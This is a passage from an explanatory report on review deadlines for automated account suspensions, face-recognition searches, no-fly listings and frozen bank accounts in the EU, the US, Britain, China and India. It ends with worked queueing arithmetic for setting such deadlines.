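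A more natural way to reconcile the limits is to note that the duty to correct does not depend on a request. On that view, a platform has two weeks to find its own mistakes, and it risks missing the deadline if it waits for complaints. Careful platforms would then check every suspension within two weeks, including those of workers who never found the appeal form. Few platforms are likely to adopt this reading voluntarily. National parliaments could settle the question, because the directive allows them to adopt rules that are better for workers. For example, they could give platforms three days to reply and require them to restore the account on the day they admit the mistake.

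### People and countries without the two weeks

The rules on reasons, review and correction do not cover "business users", a term from a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces that roughly means people who use a platform to sell their own goods or services to consumers. A freelance plumber who finds customers through an app may well be a business user, but a ride-hailing driver may not be, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and does more than introduce drivers to passengers.

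The 2019 regulation entitles business users to reasons for a suspension, usually 30 days' notice before a platform closes their account, and a way to complain. But the platform only has to handle complaints within a reasonable time. Platforms therefore have some incentive to argue that their workers are business users, much as the English police moved suspects from bail to a status without a time limit. Platforms would gain less than the police did, because the rule that a human must take the decision still applies to business users.

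In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, Wray (2026) reports the European Commission's view that the directive does not cover people who work without a registered account, often because they are undocumented. People hired by a subcontractor have the same rights as others the directive covers. Wray argues that the company running the software must carry out their reviews, which makes sense because a subcontractor may be unable to unlock the account.

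A directive must also become national law before workers can normally rely on it against a private company. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for doing this. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, identified the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

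On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take late governments to the Court of Justice, which can fine them, but this is slow. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistle-blower directive due in December 2021.

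### How much human involvement is enough

Workers in the other 23 countries can still rely on the older General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the EU since 2018. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if, for instance, a contract makes them necessary, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The company has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

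The weakness of this right is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to escape it by having an employee approve what the software recommends. Dutch courts had to decide whether that works when drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber, which has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The drivers had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud.

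In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's dismissals of drivers were not automated decisions. Uber had explained that a specialist team investigated the fraud signals and that at least two employees had to agree before a driver was dismissed. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the dismissals were automated decisions because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its employees assessed or what qualified them to do it, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had made the decisions.

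The two courts disagreed mainly about what Uber had to prove. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that people had exercised judgement in these cases. The appeal court's approach is better, because a rule that two employees must agree shows very little if both trust the software. To meet this standard, a company should record what each employee looked at and why they agreed, and should hear from the driver before deciding.

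The EU's Court of Justice has also taken a broad view of automated decisions. In December 2023 it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender then relies on heavily. The score still counts as an automated decision even if an employee at the lender formally refuses the loan.

These rulings should matter for the Platform Work Directive, because a worker can make the same argument about a suspension that a human has formally "taken". The rule would achieve little if one click on the software's recommendation were enough, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice from a machine.

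The appeal ruling came about two and a half years after the drivers sued. Regulators can act for many drivers at once. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The fine may make companies staff their reviews properly, but it comes too late to help a driver who needed the account the week they lost it.

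### Complaints about social media accounts

The main EU law for social media is the Digital Services Act, which has applied to nearly all online platforms since February 2024. A platform that suspends an account must give its reasons by the time the suspension starts. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a timely way, under the supervision of qualified staff, and may not decide it by automated means alone. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

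The act does not define "timely". American courts disagreed about the meaning of "promptly" for sixteen years before the Supreme Court chose 48 hours, even though all the cases involved arrests. A timely answer may have to come much sooner for a hacked business account than for a forgotten profile, and users so far have little basis for proving that a platform was late.

Users can also go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. It should decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or within 180 if the case is very complex. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers suspensions on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *A New Way to Challenge Unfair Account Suspensions*. It is free for users, but its decisions are not binding, and platforms only have to engage with it in good faith.

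To review a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. This works when a single post caused the ban, but less well when the platform counted many violations over a year or when a hacker wrote the post.

According to the European Commission, platforms reversed about 30 percent of the moderation decisions that EU users contested internally in the act's first two years. The centre's first transparency report, from 2025, covered about 1,500 decisions, more than three quarters of which went against the platform. Those include cases the user won by default because the platform failed to supply the content. A default decision helps the user if the platform obeys it, but it doesn't show that the platform's original decision was wrong, because nobody examined it.

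Most of these disputes concerned posts, so the rates may not hold for suspended accounts. People who complain also tend to have better cases than people who do not. Neither figure shows how many days anyone waited. Platforms could easily publish waiting times because their systems record when each complaint arrives and closes.

### Meta's account bans in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of the enforcement on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years, and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. People would keep a "key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the firmer commitment that expert teams make the final decision on those appeals.

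The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

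A person may have read Hanson's appeal, since a week is long enough to read a file and the refusal does not show who wrote it. Complaints from users who were refused within moments are stronger evidence that no person looked, because nobody can assess an account with years of posts that quickly. Meta may mean that a person decides the appeals that get past an automated filter. If so, "the final decision" describes only some appeals, and the company should publish how many.

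Because Hanson lives in Portugal, EU law bars Meta from deciding her complaint by machine alone and requires it to tell her that she can go to an outside dispute body. If Meta's refusal really didn't mention this, it left out the information she most needed.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had imposed the five bans the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defense of the new software, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

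The 13 percent figure is also hard to interpret without the human staff's error rate. If staff got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the new tools would get 8.7 wrong, but if staff got only 1 in 100 wrong, almost nothing would change for an individual user. A system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes in total if it decides many more cases.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, most of which nobody would think of removing, and it allows up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. The share of removals that were wrong would be more useful. For account bans, the report gives neither the share of all accounts that were wrongly banned nor the share of bans that were wrong. Meta also reports that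 a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a very short time in late 2025, which shows how quickly a single fault can increase the number of appeals awaiting review.

The volume of disabled accounts is the best argument for Meta's caution about human review. McConnell, who sits on the board that reviews Meta's decisions, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the company disables billions of accounts a year. A large share of these must be fake accounts made by software. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, a submission to that board, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts per second, while each human review is expensive. They therefore recommend requiring human review before a permanent ban only for established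 accounts run by real people, together with a "time-bound appeals process". This is a sensible way to ration reviewers, though they do not suggest a number of days.

### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, first ruled on a permanent account ban in June 2026. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, along with other abuse. Meta referred the case to the Board, whose charter does not let it take such appeals from users.

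The Board upheld the ban because the threats were credible and severe, but it was much more critical of the process. Meta had acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then it missed them on the first review. The Board also found Meta's published rules incomplete and contradictory. According to one page, a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, but another page sets the threshold at ten strikes.

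Meta chose a case in which the ban was clearly justified, so the ruling shows little about how often bans are wrong. The more than 750 public comments are more informative, though they come from people upset enough to write. Many had lost accounts for reasons they did not understand, and some complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called this evidence anecdotal but took it seriously. It concluded that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process looks at the same information again. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and companies to prioritize human review in "edge cases".

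The Board proposed no time limit for deciding an appeal. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made suggestions for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations, and Meta does not have to respond to them. The omission is unfortunate because a company could follow every suggestion on appeals and still take a year to answer one. The Board did want users to be able to check the status of a pending appeal, which would at least let them see how long it has been open.

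Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It can stop a user from broadcasting live for a while, but the next step is a permanent ban. The Board suggested that a long but "time-bound" suspension might be fairer in some serious cases. This would limit how long a user could lose an account, but it would help people like Rodney less, because losing an account for several months may already do them severe damage.

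### Seattle's law and Oklahoma's bill

US federal law sets no general deadline for reviewing a suspended account, and local rules vary. California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, requires app companies to offer an appeal to drivers whose contracts they terminate, but sets no deadline for deciding it.

Seattle has one of the most detailed laws, in force since January 2025. App companies must normally give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating an account, except for egregious misconduct. The worker has 90 days from receiving the notice to challenge the decision. The company then has 14 days to respond, and someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the response.

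These periods fit together better than the EU's. A Seattle driver who objects on the day of the notice should have an answer by the day the account would close, and can keep earning in the meantime. A slow review burdens the company, which still has a driver it wants to remove. The exception for egregious misconduct is necessary, but drivers accused of it lose their income at once and may wait two weeks for an answer, even though a false accusation of assault is among the most damaging mistakes a platform can make.

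According to BillTrack50's *OK HB3523* (2026), Oklahoma's HB 3523 would have applied to social media platforms with more than 100 million monthly users. Before suspending an account, a platform would have had to send the user its evidence, give the user at least seven business days to respond to a human decision-maker, and issue a written decision. To prevent imminent harm, a platform could have restricted the account first, but it would then have had 24 hours to send notice and seven days to complete a full hearing. If it could not justify the restriction, it would have had to restore the account. Users could have sued for $10,000 per violation.

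HB 3523 remained a proposal. BillTrack50 lists a committee hearing on 9 February 2026 as the last action, and LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3523* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee a few days earlier. The legislative session ended in May.

The emergency procedure is still the most interesting part, because it would have required a hearing even without an appeal and made the platform justify itself. The rest was probably unworkable, because a platform that removes millions of fake accounts cannot give each one a week to respond and a hearing before a human, and the bill's summary mentions no exception for accounts created by software. With $10,000 at stake for each violation, spammers could have benefited from the law more than ordinary users.

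### Deadlines that bind the user

Companies are more willing to set deadlines for their users than for themselves. Since 28 January 2026, app developers whose accounts Google terminates have had 180 days to appeal before the matter is closed, according to Google's *Account termination appeal time limit*. Developers who appeal late in that period and lose get another 30 days to send new information, but Google has set no deadline for its own decision.

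| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time the user has to complain | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Four EU states met the deadline for national laws | No limit in the directive | Two weeks |
| Data protection right to human intervention | Law across the EU | No fixed limit | One month, or three if complex |
| Digital Services Act, complaint to the platform | Law across the EU | At least six months | "Timely" |
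| Digital Services Act, outside dispute body | Law across the EU | Depends on the body | 90 days, or 180 if very complex |
| Seattle's deactivation law | Law in one city | 90 days from the notice | 14 days |
| Oklahoma HB 3523 | Proposal only | One internal appeal | Seven days for a hearing after an emergency restriction |
| Google Play | Company policy | 180 days | No limit |

Google gives two reasons for the cut-off. It expects to review appeals faster without old ones in the queue, and it has found that nearly all successful appeals are resolved within six months. The first is reasonable, since evidence goes stale and files can't stay open indefinitely. But the second is weak evidence of how fast Google reviews appeals, because it would be true even if most successful appeals took five months, and it leaves out developers whose appeals failed.

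Google's 180-day limit may also be slightly too short in the EU. Six months are 181 to 184 days, so developers would lose up to four days if Google applied its limit strictly to complaints under the Digital Services Act. Google may well handle those complaints separately.

A developer who appeals on day 181 has lost the account for good, even if Google terminated it by mistake. But Google can take 181 days to answer an appeal filed on the first day without breaking any of its own rules, and the account stays closed while the developer waits.

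## Review deadlines for face matches, travel bans and frozen bank accounts

Deadlines for face matches, travel bans and frozen accounts differ most in who must meet them and what happens when nobody answers. Police in the EU who turn on live face recognition in an emergency must ask for permission within 24 hours, but EU law sets no deadline for the answer. A British bank that reports suspicious money may release it if the authorities do not respond within seven working days.

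### The AI Act's 24 and 48 hours

The EU's AI Act separates live recognition, which compares people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces, from searches of recorded images, such as shop footage. Police may use live recognition in public places for only three purposes, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

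Each live use normally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. If an emergency makes that impossible, police may start without it. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's preamble, gives them 24 hours to request approval and explain why they could not ask earlier. For recorded images, the Commission's *Article 26* allows up to 48 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data from that use.

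European police only have to request approval within those 48 hours. The United States also has a 48-hour limit, for arrests without a warrant, but there a judge must have decided by the deadline.

Neither rule sets a time limit for the authority to answer. Suppose police turn on a camera system at a railway station at 18:00 on Friday and send their request at 17:00 on Saturday, an hour before the deadline. If a judge refuses on Wednesday morning, the system may have scanned travellers for more than four days without approval. Police must keep an urgent use to the minimum necessary, which should often end it sooner, but they decide what is necessary until the judge replies.

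Italy's constitution has a rule that could close this gap. Police who detain someone in an emergency must notify a judicial authority within 48 hours, and the detention lapses unless that authority confirms it within the next 48 hours. EU countries may adopt stricter rules on face recognition than the Act requires, so a national parliament could add a similar deadline for confirmation.

The AI Act's deadlines also concern the use of the system, not the person it flags. A judge who approves a search decides whether the police had good reason to look for somebody, but doesn't decide whether the man they stopped at the ticket barrier is that person. A US appeals court relied on a similar distinction when it refused to count search warrants as a review of Roberto Pabon's detention. If police arrest the man at the barrier, national criminal law sets a separate deadline for reviewing his detention.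 If they question him for twenty minutes and let him go, the judge's decision will come long after he has left, and these rules don't give him a review of the stop.

The Act offers some protection against a false match by barring police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This check should come before an arrest, so it could help a misidentified person more than either deadline, provided the second person looks at the images before learning the first one's conclusion.

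### What already applies, and where

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed much of the Act. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which include the 48-hour rule, but left the limits on live recognition in force.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live recognition, including the 24-hour request | 2 February 2025 |
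| 48-hour request for searches of recorded images | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| The same request, for systems that public authorities already use by then and do not significantly redesign | 2 August 2030 |

Cooley, a law firm, gives 2030 as the compliance date for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities. The regulation is narrower, because it puts that date in a paragraph about systems already in service. A police force that buys a new search tool in 2028 would therefore have to follow the 48-hour rule from the start.

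The delay happened mainly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Late standards are a good reason to give manufacturers more time, but police do not need a technical standard to send a judge a request. The 48-hour rule seems to have been delayed only because it is in the same chapter as the rules for manufacturers. The article on human oversight, to which the Forum links the two-person check, is also in that chapter, so police could argue that the check does not bind them until December 2027 either.

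Live recognition also needs a national law. The campaign group EDRi wrote in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed it. Sweden has allowed it since 1 July 2026. The Swedish parliament's notice *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* explains that police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, and that in urgent cases they must apply for one within 24 hours. The UN Human Rights Committee would not accept a prosecutor as an independent reviewer of a detention. A camera search is less serious than a detention, but the prosecutor may still want the suspect found as much as the police do.

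Italy followed on 30 September, when a decree requiring judicial authorisation took effect, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The government had changed the text after the European Commission publicly pointed out that the Act prohibits face recognition in public places. The final version added checks by both a prosecutor and a judge and ruled out a permanent biometric archive, as Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reported that Italy had switched on live recognition by October.

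Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* counts Sweden among a growing number of European states that allow the technology. The Swedish and Italian rules are only months old, too new to show how quickly prosecutors and judges answer urgent requests. Governments could easily measure this from the start by recording the time of each request and reply.

### Ten months from match to release

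The case of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, shows how a false match can pass several human checks. In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in the city. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Williams as a possible match. They warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

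A Detroit detective put the photo in a line-up of six and had it shown to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate signed a warrant for his arrest. On 9 January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters.

Around noon the next day, two detectives showed him pictures from the shop. He held one up beside his face, and one of the detectives said the computer must have got it wrong. The police still kept him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest and some ten months after the match. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

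The software only produced candidates. People chose Williams, confirmed the choice and approved the arrest. The line-up should have caught the mistake, but it was not independent of the software. A face-recognition search finds people who look like the person in the picture, so a witness who has seen only that picture will probably notice the resemblance too. Detroit accepted this in 2024, when it paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

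A review deadline would have done little for him. The 48-hour rule for US arrests would not have applied, because it covers only arrests without a warrant. The EU's 48-hour rule would not have covered the search either, because it exempts the first identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exempts the searches most likely to bring a stranger into an investigation, though it makes some sense, since police can hardly justify targeting a person they have not yet identified. The ban on decisions based "solely" on the system might not have helped, because the police could have said they also relied on the line-up.

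The police should have compared Williams with the video before arresting him, and they had ten months to do it. They also needed a faster way to release him, because he spent the afternoon in custody even though the detectives recognised the error within minutes of meeting him.

### Getting off the US no-fly list

The US no-fly list combines a human decision with an automated one. Security agencies nominate people they consider a threat to aviation or national security, and staff at a screening centre run by the FBI decide whether to list them. Software then compares passengers' names and dates of birth with the list and blocks the boarding pass if it finds a match. An error can come from the software, which may confuse two people with similar names, or from the officials who made the list.

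The Department of Homeland Security handles both kinds of complaint through one redress programme. Most applicants are not on the list. A traveller whom the software keeps matching to someone else can get a number to enter when booking. This works well because it changes the data the software uses, so the same mistake should not recur on the next trip.

People who really are on the list have a harder time. The government used to refuse to confirm whether anyone was listed, but in 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that this denied travellers a fair process. US citizens and permanent residents who have been denied boarding can now learn whether they are on the list. They may receive a summary of the reasons, if the government thinks it can release one, and they can respond in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision.

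Federal law requires this process to be "timely and fair" but sets no deadline. Travellers normally have 60 days to ask a court to review the final decision. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that appeals in the redress programme had taken about nine months on average over the previous three fiscal years, although the department's letters had told applicants to expect a decision within 60 days. These figures predate the present procedure, so they do not show how long people wait now.

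The government says it also rechecks the records of US citizens and residents twice a year. Most systems for suspending accounts have no recurring review that happens without a request. But the people who recheck the records belong to the system that made the listing, and the person on the list cannot take part.

In November 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The authorities let her fly home the next day, but she could not return to the United States because officials had revoked her visa. She asked for a correction that March and received a letter about a year later that did not say whether she had been on any list. The agent learned of his error only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under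 oath.

The judge who ruled for her in 2014 compared such information to "a bad credit report that will never go away", because it spreads from one government database to others. Reviewers who find a mistake should therefore correct every copy as well as lift the first restriction quickly. Otherwise, another system may impose a new restriction on the same false grounds.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned what happens when the government lifts a restriction before a court can examine it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, was travelling in Africa in 2010 when he learned that he was on the No Fly List. According to his lawsuit, FBI agents offered to help take him off it if he became an informant on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused, and sued in 2013. In 2016 the government removed him from the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case because he could fly again. It later promised not to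 put him back on the list based on the information it had at the time.

The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue. Under its promise, the government could still put him back on the list if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque, and it had not said why it listed him. The Court did not decide whether the listing had been unlawful, but its ruling made it harder for the government to avoid review by restoring someone's freedom before the case is decided. Canadian prisons could avoid review in a similar way, by moving people out of isolation before the external reviewer decided.

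### Red codes in Henan

During the pandemic, Chinese cities used health codes on people's phones to control who could travel. Software normally set each code's colour from test results, travel history and contact with infected people. A green code let its owner take trains and enter buildings, while a red one could lead to quarantine.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In June, customers who planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red although they had no known link to an outbreak. Public anger forced the city to investigate. On 22 June it announced that officials had improperly given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and scanned a code there, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a code that somebody sent them.

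The city disciplined five people. Unlike the Detroit police, who were misled by faulty software, they had overruled the health criteria themselves, and the software then enforced their decision wherever someone checked a phone. Requiring a human to make every decision would not have protected the depositors, because humans made this one.

A reviewer could have found the abuse quickly by asking which test result or contact justified each red code. The review would have had to be fast, because a green code a week later is little help to someone who has missed a protest. The reviewer would also have had to be independent of the city government. The depositors had no such person to turn to, and they got their answer because the story spread across the country.

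### Britain's seven working days

Most account freezes also begin with software. British banks use it to flag unusual transactions, but a member of staff then decides whether to suspect money laundering. English courts require only that the employee thinks there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the money is criminal. A bank that suspects this risks prosecution if it moves the money without reporting its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and getting consent.

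The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 then gives the agency seven working days to refuse. If it does not reply, the law treats its silence as consent. If it refuses, the money stays where it is for another 31 days while investigators decide whether to go to court. Since 2017 a judge has been able to extend this period by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 more days. If a hypothetical bank had sent its report on Monday, 2 March 2026, the limits would have been as follows.

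| Latest date | What ends | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The agency's time to refuse | 9 |
| 10 April | The 31 days after a refusal on 11 March | 39 |
| 13 October | All possible extensions by a judge | 225 |

This is one of the better time limits on automated restrictions. It starts without a request from the customer and binds the authority that has to answer. The freeze lapses when the time runs out unless a judge extends it, and the judge must find that investigators are working diligently and need more time. In 2006 the Court of Appeal accepted the first two periods as a workable balance between the customer's interests and the fight against money laundering.

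The agency received more than 62,000 requests for consent in the year to March 2020, or roughly 250 per working day, and it refuses only a small minority. Cases leave the queue after seven working days whether or not anyone has looked at them, so a backlog like the one in English care detention cannot build up. This protects customers from waiting indefinitely, but if the agency were short of staff, payments would go through unexamined instead of being reviewed late.

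However, the time limit starts only when the bank files its report, so it excludes the time the bank takes to examine the software's alert. The agency then decides whether investigators want to stop the money, which is a different question from whether the bank's suspicion was reasonable. The agency's consent protects the bank from prosecution, but the bank can still close the account.

The customer may not know any of this, because telling someone about a report can be a crime if it could harm an investigation. A judge may not see the case for the first 39 days, and a customer who cannot pay rent in the meantime may get no explanation from the bank. The automatic expiry is important because these customers are in no position to ask for a review.

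A newer rule suits ordinary fraud alerts better. Since October 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days to contact the customer or the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day. The limit is short because the bank often only needs to ask the customer whether a stranger talked them into making the payment.

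### India's frozen accounts

Indian fraud victims can call a national helpline, 1930, or file a complaint online. The complaint goes to the victim's bank through a shared computer system, and from there to each bank that received part of the money. The banks can block whatever money they find within hours, often before the police have investigated the people whose accounts it passed through.

The system is built to act fast because fraudsters move money quickly through several accounts. By mid-2025 the government credited it with saving about 55 billion rupees across some 1.8 million complaints, but did not publish how many innocent people lost access to their accounts, or for how long. In Kerala, small traders found their whole accounts frozen after a customer paid them with money from a fraud elsewhere in the country.

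India's law on police seizures requires officers to report a freeze to a magistrate "forthwith". In *Shento Varghese v. Julfikar Husen* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a late report does not invalidate the freeze, though the officer may face disciplinary action. By contrast, a late charge sheet can let a suspect go free on default bail. An account holder whose case never reached a magistrate still has to sue, and may have to do so in the distant state where the victim complained. High courts have also disagreed about whether police may freeze suspected proceeds of crime without a magistrate's order.

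In January 2026 the Home Ministry approved a procedure with a firmer limit. According to Indian press reports, banks should lift a hold after 90 days if no court or other authority has issued an order about the money. This lapse rule should help people whose cases the police have forgotten. But 90 days is a long time for a shop that buys its stock with the previous day's takings, and nobody has published figures on whether banks follow the rule.

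In 2023 the Kerala High Court told banks to block only the disputed amount and leave the rest of the account open, which helps account holders from the first day. The court gave the police up to eight months to say whether the holds should continue, but a trader who received 500 suspicious rupees can wait for a review much more easily if the bank has frozen only those 500 rupees.

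## How to calculate a deadline for an automated restriction

A company or regulator can calculate a review deadline mainly from how many restrictions a system imposes, how many are wrongful, how long a review takes and how much each day of waiting harms the person. The examples below use assumed, round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to check, and anyone with real figures can replace them.

### The first review

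Suppose a platform imposes 10,000 restrictions a day, 2 percent of them are wrongful, and an employee reviews every one. Each day's batch then includes 200 people whom the platform should have left alone. If they wait two days for the review, they lose 400 days between them, and if they wait 14 days, they lose 2,800. The formula is

wrongful person-days per daily batch = restrictions per day × wrongful share × days until review

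The reviewers' workload does not depend on how long each case waits for review. At 12 minutes per case, 10,000 cases a day take 2,000 hours to review, which requires about 250 people on eight-hour shifts.

| Wait for the first review | Wrongful person-days per daily batch | Cases waiting at any time | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 400 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 70,000 | 2,000 |
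| 14 days | 2,800 | 140,000 | 2,000 |

A platform that moves from a two-day wait to a 14-day wait saves staff time only once, because its reviewers can stop work for 12 days while the queue grows. After that it needs the same 250 people as before and, by Little's law, has more cases open at any moment. A long wait can also save work if people leave or give up before anyone reaches their case, as often happens in English care detention, but only because their reviews are never done.

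### Three days at triple the usual number

A better argument for a longer deadline is that the number of cases fluctuates. Suppose reviewers can handle 11,000 cases a day, and the system imposes 30,000 restrictions a day for three days before returning to 10,000. The backlog grows by 19,000 cases a day to 57,000. A person whose restriction starts at the end of the third day waits about five days (57,000 ÷ 11,000). Reviewers then finish 1,000 more cases a day than arrive, so they need 57 days to clear the backlog.

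With a two-day deadline, the platform would be late for everyone restricted over about 37 days. With a seven-day deadline, it would never be late, but people could wait a week even when there is no surge, since reviews tend to slow towards the time allowed. It might be better to require review within two days and allow seven when daily restrictions exceed, say, twice their usual number. The exception should depend on the number of restrictions, which the system logs, and not on a shortage of reviewers.

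Spare capacity makes a large difference to the recovery.

| | Capacity of 11,000 a day | Capacity of 12,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog after the surge | 57,000 | 54,000 |
| Longest wait | 5.2 days | 4.5 days |
| Time to clear the backlog | 57 days | 27 days |
| Extra wrongful person-days | 34,200 | 16,200 |

In each surge, the larger team spares wrongly restricted people a total of 18,000 days of restriction. At $100 a day, roughly what the suspended delivery driver lost, those days are worth $1.8 million. If a review costs $10, the extra capacity costs $10,000 a day, so it is worth having if a surge like this comes at least once every 180 days.

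This assumes that 2 percent of restrictions are wrongful during the surge too. If a badly set threshold caused the surge, most of the extra restrictions could be wrongful. Someone should therefore check a few hundred of them for a shared fault on the first day.

A longer deadline does not help if the increase lasts. The AI developer Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the next six months it banned 11.4 million, and appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If appeals to the platform in the example rose eightfold and its capacity stayed at 11,000, the wait would grow by more than six days every day. Anthropic tells banned users that it will answer appeals "as soon as we can", which sets no limit on how long they might wait.

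Large platforms can plan for this in more detail than simple arithmetic allows. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built of its human review queues. One problem the company faces is forecasting how many reviewers it will need.

### Which case to open first

The order of review matters most when there is a backlog. A simple rule is to start with the cases where each minute of review prevents the most harm. Suppose a driver's suspension has a 10 percent chance of being wrongful, costs the driver $100 a day and takes 10 minutes to check. The expected harm is $10 a day, or $1 a day for each minute of review. Suppose a shop's frozen account has a 3 percent chance of being wrongful, costs the owner $1,000 a day and takes an hour to check. The expected harm is $30 a day, but only 50 cents a day for each minute of review, so the reviewer should check the driver's case first.

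This rule can fail when the harm from waiting is uncertain. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new video that may spread widely or that nobody may watch. Its expected harm is high, so a simple rule puts it first. But if reviewers handle a steadier case first, they will soon see whether the video is spreading, and they can skip it if it isn't. An account suspension is similar if the user may clear it within the hour by submitting a new selfie.

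Gocmen and colleagues tested a rule that takes this into account, using real view counts from YouTube and invented probabilities that a video broke the rules. It prevented as many harmful views as existing methods with 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours. The simulations covered harmful posts that stay online while awaiting review, so the saving may differ for people locked out while they wait.

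### How often to review again

The interval between recurring reviews needs a separate calculation. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *h* the daily harm of an unjustified restriction and *r* the daily chance that the justification ends. If reviews take place every *T* days, they cost *c*/*T* per day.

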